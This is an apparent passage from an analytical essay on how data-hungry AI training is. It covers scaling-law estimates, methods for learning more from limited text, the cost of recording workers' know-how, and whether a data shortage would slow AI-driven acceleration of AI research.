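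That factor takes a few steps to derive. With a fixed amount of computation, making a model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text. The model is the best size when such a change makes no difference to the loss, which happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The loss from limited size is then b/a times the loss from limited data. An infinitely large model has no loss from limited size, so it can have more loss from limited data and still reach the same total. If it needs D∞ tokens, then

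B/D∞^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and therefore

D/D∞ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The result hardly changes with the choice of exponents. The table uses the published exponents, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, and a newer set from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026).

| Exponents | a (size) | b (data) | Saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5x |
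| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1x |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5x |

These savings apply to models of the best size for their training budget. Developers often train smaller models on more text, so increasing the size of those models could save more. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, an infinitely large model would need about 33 times less text to match it, which is still more than 2,000 times what a person hears and reads.

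The formula may also overestimate how well large models perform. It assumes that having less text reduces performance equally at every model size, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reduction is greater for larger models.

So size alone won't close the gap. The calculation can't show how hard it would be to find a better method, because its constants describe the methods developers were already using. It also relies on loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A person would probably be worse at that than a language model, so two learners with the same loss may not be equally skilled.

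### Getting more from the same text

Developers don't have to make AI learn the way people do. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that training on the same data several times is irrelevant to comparing people with AI, but useful to anyone with plenty of computation and little data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) similarly treats several new methods as competing ways for developers to use spare computation once the text runs out.

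*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model can be if it is trained on only 200 million tokens of web text but with unlimited computation. Patel's figure for a person is also 200 million. The usual approach is to train a larger model and go through the text more times, but beyond a point this made the results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it memorised the text.

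Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Their second remedy was an ensemble, in which they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the team estimated a single model of unlimited size would do.

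An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes through the text, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training the ensemble took nearly 50 times as much computation as training the best standard model. An ensemble also takes more computation to run, but distillation removes most of this extra computation. The team trained one 300-million-parameter model on text written by an ensemble of eight, and the single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

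Another approach changes what the model has to predict. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token, so each pass over a text gives it the same prediction tasks. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and the hidden tokens change on every pass. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that a diffusion model did about as well with 500 million distinct tokens as an ordinary one did with 1.5 billion. After 480 passes over one billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also found that diffusion models do better than ordinary ones when text is scarce, but only after much more computation.

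Much of this advantage came from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two models are roughly level. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and attributed most of the benefit to hiding tokens, which developers can also do with ordinary models. When Xu and colleagues added this to a model with strong weight decay, the improvement was equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text.

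*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways to vary the text on each pass. An ordinary 150-million-parameter model stopped improving after 16 passes over 75 million tokens. Replacing some words at random, reading some passages backwards and sometimes predicting a later token lowered its best loss from 4.015 to 3.805. But the experiments used even weaker weight decay than usual, so a better-tuned ordinary model might have made up some of the difference.

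The Stanford team also had an outside model rewrite each document 32 times (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 2026). They got better results by splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations that linked one piece to the next. The outside model had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, which makes this a poor test of learning from little data, although the team doesn't think the extra data explains all of the gain.

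| Change | Distinct tokens | Data saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 2.09x | Best standard model |
| Five models of that size, averaged | 200 million | 3.75x | Best standard model |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.17x | Best standard model |
| Diffusion | 500 million | About 3x | Ordinary model with the usual weight decay |
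| Hiding random tokens | 200 to 400 million | About 1.3x | Model with strong weight decay |
| 32 rewrites of each document | 200 million | 1.48x | Model with strong weight decay |
| Explanations inserted into each document | 200 million | 1.80x | Model with strong weight decay |

These savings are useful but tiny compared with the gap between people and models. The largest would make 200 million tokens as useful as about one billion, while Patel's comparison is with tens of trillions.

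The savings may not last at larger scales either. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that their gains will persist beyond that. Qin and colleagues found that repeated text loses value as models grow. By their formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, repeating text any number of times adds at most about four times the value of the original text for a 600-million-parameter model, and about 0.6 times for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than any they tested. They didn't study ensembles, whose gains could shrink less as models grow.

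### Learning how a workplace does things

A bank that wants a model to value companies the way its own analysts do could put 50 past valuations in the prompt, along with senior colleagues' comments on each draft. The model might infer that this bank always removes one-off property sales and distrusts forecasts that depend on opening many new shops, even if nobody wrote those rules down. Models already learn this way in everyday use, and it works best when the practice is clear from the documents.

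The size of the prompt limits how much a model can learn this way. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, one million tokens would hold about 375 hours of experience, or nine weeks of full-time work. The model also starts over with each new prompt, so a colleague's correction lasts only if someone saves it. An AI assistant can keep notes for itself, but they contain only what it manages to put into words.

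Continual learning would avoid this by updating the model's parameters as it works. The customer-support assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study shows what this might achieve, but its developer trained it on many chats before deployment. A model that learned continually would have to improve from a handful of new cases each day without losing its old skills.

Training on a small amount of new material is inefficient. In the slides for his talk *Back to the future*, Hashimoto describes trying to teach a model the contents of a few hundred books. Training on the books alone worked poorly, partly because a model that learns a fact stated in one direction may not be able to use it in the other. His team had a model pick out people, things and ideas from the books and write new passages about how they were related. The more of these passages the model trained on, the better it answered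 questions without access to the books.

Hashimoto, who also worked on the Stanford experiments, still lists it as an open question whether enough computation can make training as effective as putting the same material in the prompt. Workplace habits are probably harder to teach than facts from books, because rewriting existing text can't restore cues that nobody recorded. In late 2026, continual learning on the job still seems to be mainly a research problem. The closest thing to a commercial version is the OpenAI service that Kourabi and Patel describe, which trains models on a customer's own tasks.

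### Does inefficient learning matter?

Patel himself points out that a developer can pay to train a model once and then use what it learned billions of times. Hiring 100 experts for a year to teach a model one skill would cost about $22 million at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, or around two cents per use over a billion uses. If the skill is a procedure that one company carries out 10,000 times, the training costs about $2,200 per use, and paying a person would often be cheaper.

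Developers can therefore use very inefficient methods to teach AI common tasks. They can't do the same for every company's own way of working, or for problems nobody foresaw. Patel thinks even software engineering has many unforeseen problems, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He says AI companies plan to handle such jobs by automating AI research first and leaving the learning problem to the automated researchers.

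Reed's objection, that no learner can use data that doesn't exist, holds for the impurity in Fogbank. But the data for most jobs is missing only because nobody recorded it, and a new hire soon gathers some by watching and trying. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same. It might learn in an afternoon with the analyst and her colleague what a model trained with today's methods would need thousands of recorded sessions to learn.

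The bank would still have to give the model access to its work, and some skills would take years to learn even if the model needed few examples. If the bank sells three chains of shops a year, the model would get only three sale prices a year to learn from.

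## Could a shortage of data stop AI from speeding up its own research?

In its essay of 8 September 2026, Forethought examined the plan to have automated researchers solve the problem of inefficient learning. AI systems would first have to become good enough to do AI research, and then find a better way of learning. A shortage of data could interfere with both stages. AI may not master research without records of how researchers work, and human examples will be much less useful once it moves beyond what people know.

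### The proposed loop

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips grows slowly. Better software lets the same chips train a more capable model, which then does better research and produces even better software.

Forethought dates the start from the point when a company's AI systems could make about as much research progress on their own as its researchers could make without any AI developed after 2020. People and AI together would then achieve far more than either could alone, because they are good at different things. Forethought guesses that the company would have ten times as much thinking to put into research. If thinking accounts for half of software progress and computation for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (√10), but overall AI progress would only double. Forethought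 describes these numbers as very rough.

A one-off doubling isn't enough for an explosion, which requires progress to keep accelerating. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress keeps accelerating only if each gain in AI speeds up research more than the added difficulty of finding the next gain slows it down.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic first released its coding agent. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

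These figures measure activity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses a stricter measure, the share of working days on which programmers who work on OpenAI's Codex completed a very demanding piece of code. That share rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year, which is a large increase but still leaves most days without one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI's help is strong enough for progress to go on accelerating without more people or chips. They express the requirement as

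(g_A / g_R) × x × 6.5 > 1

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, or how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. g_R is the growth rate of research effort, which includes both researchers and the computation they use. x is how much research productivity rises when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The 6.5 is the number of points the index rises with each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the first factor is 1 and x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that x is actually 9%, based on how much faster engineers say they work.

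If efficiency tripled, the index would rise by about 7 points. At 9% per point, that would make research a little less than twice as productive. On past trends, research effort would have to triple to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, so progress would slow unless the company also hired more people or bought more chips.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Ho's best guess is that software of all kinds improves tenfold a year, which would lower the requirement to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 2.5-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for pretraining the largest models would raise it to 18%. Cunningham and colleagues also think that x has been increasing. Two of them, in a note published by METR (2026), list data among several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks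 overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Knowing which experiment to run

In his interview with Transformer, Reed listed several things AI research requires besides writing code: designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computer clusters, and research "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Researchers develop taste largely by pursuing ideas that don't work out, and they seldom publish those failures.

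The record of a research project can omit much of the work behind it. The Decoder reports that contestants in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. It also reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contestants, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A model trained on the 82 successful steps would learn little about those failed ideas. When METR had six AI models try to improve on the contestants' work, they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. However, a company has reported that its agents beat a human baseline in the same contest after a large automated search.

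Entries in this contest are judged by time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without such a simple measure. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tables of data differ from those a model has learned to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips to answer each question and write a paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed.

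The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines without help. The reviewers found that the agents' first ideas resembled the human authors' own, but both rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Separate AI reviewers kept telling the agents that the work wasn't good enough. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found most of the same faults.

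Kirgis and colleagues didn't test what caused the agents' poor research judgement, and they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first conclusions. Missing data may be a cause, because experienced researchers have a feel for when a failed test is a reason to give up and when it calls for a bigger test, and finished papers rarely explain such decisions. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the team's leaders had already said publicly that they doubted runaway self-improvement was close. Stronger models have also come out since. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study is good evidence that AI can have engineering skill without research judgement, but weaker evidence about how long that gap will last.

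If a model can recognise poor research, developers could close this gap by using it as a verifier to train judgement through practice, without recording anyone. But the AI reviewers were given only bad papers, so nobody knows whether they can tell good research from bad or would reject everything.

Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. If practice at one research task continues to help only a little with others, AI companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. The companies are unusually well placed to do this because they already employ the experts and can watch the AI do real research, see where it fails and write new tests for those failures.

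A reader of the essay raised a harder problem, that good taste goes out of date. Researchers have to keep relearning which experiments are promising as the field changes, so a model that learns slowly from examples may always have outdated judgement. On this view, a software intelligence explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought's essay has a partial answer. People could keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, and an AI working without people could make up for poor judgement by checking constantly and thinking for longer. That could be enough to get started, but the extra checking would use chips, the one resource that hardly grows during such an explosion.

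### Beyond the human record

Forethought expects two further difficulties once AI is making its own discoveries. The first, which it calls the paradigm tax, is that when AI invents a technique, it will have no human-written material about it to learn from. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, rather than from the paper that introduced it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be only a handful of reports about it, so AI could match people at using techniques people invented and then do worse than them at using its own.

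The obvious remedy is for AI to write the missing tutorials, and the writing would be cheap. A million tutorials of 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost

1,000,000 × 2,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $30,000

Finding out what to write about a new technique would cost more than writing it. The people who wrote about the Transformer had tried it on many problems and seen what went wrong. A model that hasn't done this can only repeat what the first few reports contain. Small experiments wouldn't be a great burden, since 100,000 of them at $100 each would cost $10 million. But some techniques show their value only in very large training runs, which take up a lot of chips and time. The added cost is therefore likely to be small for minor improvements and large for a successor to the Transformer.

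The second difficulty begins at what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that can be drawn from human experts and their work. A good undergraduate's solution is below the ceiling, and a demonstration by a superhuman AI would be above it. Filtering web pages and hiring bankers move training data towards the ceiling by extracting quality that already exists. Above the ceiling, AI has to produce examples better than any it has seen. It might do this by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training a new model to reach the same answer quickly.

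Training data can exceed the ceiling, because experts can already check some work that is better than anything they could produce. Forethought claims that data above the ceiling is harder to make, so progress slows at the ceiling. It adds that training data in many fields has been approaching this level for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

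### Would the handicap stay the same?

Both problems slow research, but Forethought argues that neither stops it from accelerating. An AI system above the ceiling has no better human data to draw on, and neither does its successor, so both face the same disadvantage. If the first step beyond human level would have taken four months and the next one month, a data shortage might lengthen them to six months and six weeks, which still leaves the second step much faster than the first.

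The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. The table below shows, in months, how different slowdowns affect four steps that would otherwise each take half as long as the one before.

| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Only the first step takes 50% longer | 18 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
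| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| Every step takes six months longer | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 46.5 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

Forethought's inference is correct for a constant handicap, but a handicap that doubles with every step exactly cancels the acceleration. The first step of a software intelligence explosion takes 18 months in every case with a shortage, so observers couldn't tell from that step alone how the shortage would affect later ones.

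The faster the process would otherwise accelerate, the faster the handicap must grow to stop the acceleration. If each step would take half as long as the last, the handicap has to double every step. If each step would be only 20% shorter, an increase of 25% per step is enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. But according to a report on Epoch AI's list, the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results may hold back even millions of automated researchers.

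A handicap is most likely to stay constant when AI can do the extra work. If that work is writing practice tasks or checking programs, a better AI does it faster, and the delay shrinks along with the rest of the step. But if each step includes a six-month wait for people to record their work or for a very large experiment to finish, only the rest of the step gets shorter, and no step can take less than six months. By the fourth step in the table, waiting accounts for 80% of the time.

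Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole only 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make training more than twice as efficient. If AI can't improve the other process because nobody has data on how to do it well, the shortage of data limits progress more with each improvement to the first.

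Forethought suggests that the lack of human data won't get worse, because once there is none, the amount can't fall further. Even so, a substitute may not be equally hard to make for each new paradigm. A new paradigm may build on others that AI also had to learn without human material, and any misunderstandings could carry over. But a more capable AI should be better at teaching its successors. In the body of its essay, Forethought argues that the paradigm tax may apply to companies only once, because a learning method good enough to master one unfamiliar technique should work for the next. That corresponds to the second row of the table, which is more favourable than a constant handicap.

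Nobody has observed AI research beyond human level, so the best evidence comes from areas where AI has already surpassed people. AlphaZero did so in chess, where the rules make it as easy to identify the winner of a superhuman game as of a beginner's. Assuming a constant handicap is reasonable for work that stays easy to check as AI improves, including much of programming. The assumption is much weaker for research taste, because checking an idea means running an experiment, and ambitious ideas often need large experiments.

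The constant-handicap argument also depends on the assumption that progress would accelerate if data weren't a problem. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that it probably would, because software has improved faster than research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025) find in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that accounting for limited computation cuts the estimated return to research to about a third, below the level needed for acceleration. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research leads to explosive growth within six years, but the model also includes some automation in the rest of the economy, which pays for more research.

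Data affects this baseline too. Suppose half of the yearly growth in efficiency came from extracting better data from human sources, and nothing replaced it once those sources ran out. The first factor in Cunningham and colleagues' condition would drop from 1 to 0.5. A one-point gain in AI would then have to raise research productivity by 31% instead of 15%, and this higher requirement could prevent acceleration.

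Forethought accepts the same arithmetic for chips, saying that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growing training runs, an explosion could very plausibly fail. It treats data differently because it expects data quality to keep improving above the ceiling, though each improvement will take more resources. The loss is then only a delay, unless each further improvement in quality is harder to make than the last, in which case the loss is permanent and the handicap isn't constant. Ho and Whitfill have proposed experiments to isolate data's contribution to software progress, which would help show how much is at risk.

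Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though this judgement isn't based on a calculation. A constant handicap of 50% is well within that limit, but adding six months to every step in the table slightly more than doubles the total time, even though progress still accelerates.

### Would a better way of learning work everywhere?

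AI that speeds up its own research is supposed to end the data shortage by finding a learning method as data-efficient as a person's. Forethought sees several routes to such a method, including better training from scratch, synthetic data and entirely new designs. It also expects large improvements in learning from the prompt, probably once models can store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words.

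AI would develop the new method mostly on digital tasks, many of them simulated, and skills learned in one simulation often fail in another. Forethought replies that a training method can carry over to new tasks even when a network trained with it does not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method used to train AlphaZero works for both games. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, yet people use it to study string theory.

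The distinction is sound, but the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. AlphaZero's method carried over to other games, but those also have exact rules and a clear winner. The Transformer works in many fields, but it usually needs a great deal of data in each, whereas the plan requires efficiency. Both methods are also well known because they transferred, and a fair count would include methods that worked in one field and disappointed elsewhere. Human learning is the best of the three examples because it is both general and efficient.

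Reed draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Evolution tested learning methods on a huge variety of real problems, and he doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell which of two methods is better without a similar range of problems. He also thinks developers have a poor record of improving sample efficiency except through better data. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much training efficiency has improved.

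Forethought proposes developing a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. A method developed on programming and mathematics might be tested on learning an online role-playing game, specialised accounting software, a badly designed government computer system and a few real jobs. Companies could measure how well the method carries over and try again, whereas evolution never selected humans for their ability to do string theory.

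This answers a good part of Reed's objection, because judging a learning method takes far fewer real tasks than training a model for every job. But AI researchers would compare many methods, and some would do well by luck. If 1,000 equally good methods each attempted 400 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each task, the best score would typically be about 58%. The company would need fresh tasks to find out that the top-scoring method was no better than the rest. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't help if they all lacked something that matters in real work, such as customers who change their minds.

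Reed's objection is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company doesn't have to simulate this work, because it can give a new learning method to an AI that does research and see whether its experiments get better. This tests the method only on work that is done on computers and often gives results within days. The method might do just as well in a job where results take months and depend on other people, but the company would have to try it there to find out.

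## How much faster would AI advance if the missing know-how were available?

If experts in every field recorded their work and AI companies got all the recordings they asked for, AI would probably become better at many jobs. But this could be a one-time gain. Progress would stay faster only if the supply of data kept growing or the data made research itself more productive.

### One large library or a growing supply

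Adding more data on a job brings diminishing returns. If an AI system's productivity at a job is proportional to the amount of data on that job raised to the power 0.2, then ten times as much data makes the system 10^0.2, or about 1.58, times as productive. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) use an exponent of 0.2 in many of their simulations in *Data-Driven Automation*.

The table follows three developers who each start with 100 units of data. The first adds 20 units a year. The second does the same but also buys a library of 900 units at the start. The third increases its stock by 61% a year, the growth needed to raise productivity by 10% a year (1.1^5 = 1.61).

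| Year | 20 units a year | Library of 900 units, then 20 a year | Stock grows 61% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 2.59 |

The developer that buys the library is ahead for about five years. But after the purchase it improves by only 4% in ten years, compared with 25% for the developer without the library, because 20 new units add little to a stock of 1,000. The developer with the growing supply does best in the end, but by year 10 it needs almost 12,000 units. Past work can't supply that growth for long, so the data would have to come from AI systems in use, with more use producing more data.

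### The price of recording every job

Forethought's example of 1,000 people recording their work for four months gives 4,000 months, or 333 years, of experience in one job. At an assumed $10,000 per person per month, recording one occupation would cost roughly $40 million. The official US classification lists 867 detailed occupations, so recording all of them would cost about $35 billion, slightly more than OpenAI plans to spend on training models in 2026. This estimate excludes equipment, data cleaning, and whatever employers would charge for their secrets, if they agreed to sell them.

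At 160 hours a month, the recordings would contain 640,000 hours of work per occupation and 555 million hours in total. Mercor's experts work about 13 million hours a year, so at that rate the project would take 43 years. Finishing it quickly would require 867,000 people to take part at once.

Three hundred years of experience recorded in four-month pieces is also different from a few long careers. The pieces capture rare, brief events well. Something that happens to each worker once in ten years should appear about 33 times. But they can't show a longer project from start to finish. When an analyst forecasts five years of sales for a chain of shops, no four-month recording can include both her forecast and how it turned out. Recording everyone for five years would solve this, but it would cost 15 times as much, or $520 billion, and the complete data would take at least five years to collect.

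The number of jobs that need recording may differ from the number of occupations. Hugh-Jones asks whether the unwritten skills of a town planner in Leeds would carry over to one in Bristol. If each occupation needed separate recordings from ten kinds of workplace, the cost would rise to $350 billion. If related occupations share most of their skills, it would fall. For skills that only one person in a company has, Forethought expects AI to learn by shadowing that person, which would be slower.

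Depue argues that data on the rarest parts of a job can be the most valuable. A system that does 99% of a job still needs a person for the rest, so a dataset that supplies the last 1% could let a company automate the whole job. But a situation that takes up one hour in 100,000 would appear about six times in an occupation's recordings. A person might learn to handle it from six examples, but today's training methods would probably need more.

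### Could today's models learn from it?

If each hour contained 2,000 words of speech and text, the 640,000 hours of recordings available for each occupation here would come to about 1.7 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4's training text was about 19,000 times as large. Reed guesses that recreating the internet's programming data would take at least ten billion hours of work, which is more than 15,000 times the hours available for each occupation. If other jobs needed as much data as programming did, 640,000 hours each would be far too little.

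Models probably need less data of this kind, because they can already write, reason and use a computer. A developer could train a model to imitate the recordings, and could also use them to design realistic practice tasks, write rubrics, and supply the few demonstrations that a model needs before reinforcement learning can work. With today's methods, the most likely result is a large one-time gain in AI performance at jobs where someone can quickly check the outcome, and a much smaller gain elsewhere.

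Two published forecasts that seem to differ widely cover different periods, so both could be right. Transformer reports that Reed expects the problems of gathering and using such data to lengthen AI's takeoff by several years. That delay comes before AI can learn from as few examples as people do. Forethought expects AI to have that ability after a software intelligence explosion, and guesses that automating most work in competitive industries would then take one year. AI could reach that point three years later than Forethought expects and then automate most office work in one year.

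If an AI learned as well as a person, 333 years of experience, or about eight 40-year careers, would be more than enough. Collecting the data would then take months. So the disagreement is mainly about whether a better learning method will arrive before the recordings or will depend on them. According to Transformer, sceptics think the necessary breakthroughs might take five years, 20 years or longer.

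### When ordinary work produces the data

Farboodi and colleagues study an economy in which nobody has to organise any recording, because production creates data automatically. Either people or capital, such as computers and robots, can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. One unit of capital produces this much of a task:

f × D^η

D is the amount of data on the task, and f sets how useful that data is. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so data has diminishing returns. Each unit of a task that anyone produces adds one unit of data, which never goes out of date. Workers therefore train the capital that replaces them. For example, every contract a lawyer drafts makes capital slightly better at drafting contracts.

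Whether automation spreads to every task depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, firms use about 5% less of it relative to the other when σ is 0.5 and about 41% less when σ is 5.5.

Suppose capital does two tasks that are identical except that one has twice as much data. In the model, the data-rich task's output is 2^(ση) times the other's. If η is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the ratio is only 1.07, so the task with less data gradually catches up. If σ is 5.5 instead, the ratio is 2.14, and the gap in data keeps growing.

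If σ is at most 1/η, which is 5 in this example, capital eventually takes over virtually every task. Above that threshold, automation stalls if tasks differ enough in how well they use data, because capital concentrates in the few tasks that already have the most of it. Counterintuitively, wages level off when automation is complete and keep growing when it stalls. Stalling for this reason seems unlikely across a whole economy because, for example, more software is a poor substitute for nursing.

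Stalling is even less likely when data from one task is useful for others. Farboodi and colleagues show that capital takes over every task, whatever the value of σ, if data from each task helps every other task, either directly or through a chain of related tasks. But weak links between tasks can cause a long delay. In one version of their model, a core of data-rich tasks such as programming is automated first and passes little useful data to the rest of the economy. Better data sharing within the core can even delay automation elsewhere, because it makes capital more valuable in the core.

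Complete automation can also take a very long time. If capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.2, halving that share takes 15 times as long as the process has already run. In one simulation, automation slowed noticeably after reaching about 95% of tasks. Capital could do the remaining tasks, but people were still cheaper.

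The approximate formula behind this result also shows what a library of recordings would add:

Share left to people ≈ A × (B^(1−η) + Ct)^(−η/(1−η))

B is the data available at the start, C is the rate at which production adds to it, and A is a constant. Over time, Ct becomes much larger than the term containing B, so the starting stock hardly matters. Recordings that enlarge that stock therefore advance automation early on but don't change its long-run speed. If people still do 10% of tasks and recordings multiply the data on every task by ten, people's share drops at once to about 6.3%. One period here is the time production takes to contribute as much as the original stock did, which is when Ct equals the original B^(1−η). After ten periods, people do 5.0% of tasks with the recordings and 5.5% without them. After 100 periods, they do 3.1% and 3.2%.

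The result changes if the economy reinvests some of its output in capital. More capital produces more data, data makes capital more productive, and the extra output funds still more capital. Farboodi and colleagues find that output then becomes infinite in finite time. This can't literally happen, but it means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

The acceleration could still be slow. Suppose each doubling of output makes capital 15% more productive, and equipment never wears out. Each doubling then takes 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling took 20 years, output would double infinitely many times within about 155 years. In this model, data and investment can reinforce each other, but that doesn't mean they would transform the economy within a decade.

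The model's most doubtful assumption is that ordinary work automatically produces usable data. McIntyre thinks workplace recordings are too unstructured for current methods. Farboodi and colleagues also describe a version in which capital can't do a task at all until it has enough data. If η is 0.2, doubling the productivity threshold multiplies the data needed by 2^5, or 32. A library of recordings might help most in this case, because it could make AI just useful enough for companies to start using it, and that use would then generate more and more data.

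Markets may put too little effort into starting neglected tasks. In a simplified version of their model without workers, Farboodi and colleagues compare the market with a planner who takes future data into account. When σ is below 1/η, the planner initially puts more capital into tasks with little data than the market does, because producers ignore how their data will help others later. This gives some support to Depue's proposal to begin with a census of missing data and work out what models will still be bad at in 2030.

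### When the data goes out of date

Recordings of how to weld a joint may stay useful for decades, but a record of what investors will pay for a chain of shops may not. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, allow for this kind of change. Firms in their model use data to predict the best way of making a product, and the best way keeps shifting. The further a firm's guess is from it, the worse the product. The expected squared error is

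1/Ω + u

where Ω is the firm's stock of knowledge, measured by how precise its predictions are, and u is randomness that no data can predict. If u is 1, raising Ω from 1 to 10 reduces the error from 2 to 1.1. Raising it from 10 to 100 only reduces it to 1.01.

Old data also loses value faster when a firm has more of it. The share of knowledge lost in each period is

1 − 1/(ρ² + vΩ)

where ρ measures how persistent conditions are and v measures how much they change at random. With ρ at 1 and v at 0.1, a firm whose Ω is 1 loses 9% of its knowledge each period. A firm whose Ω is 10 loses half. A very large library of recordings would therefore need frequent updating in a job that changes quickly.

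Data can still produce rapid growth for a while. A new firm with little data makes poor products, sells few of them and so collects little more data. Once it has enough data to make better products, sales and data can rise together until diminishing returns slow both. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that a firm may reasonably lose money at first to collect data. An AI product in a new field could face the same problem, and a stock of recordings might shorten the unprofitable stage.

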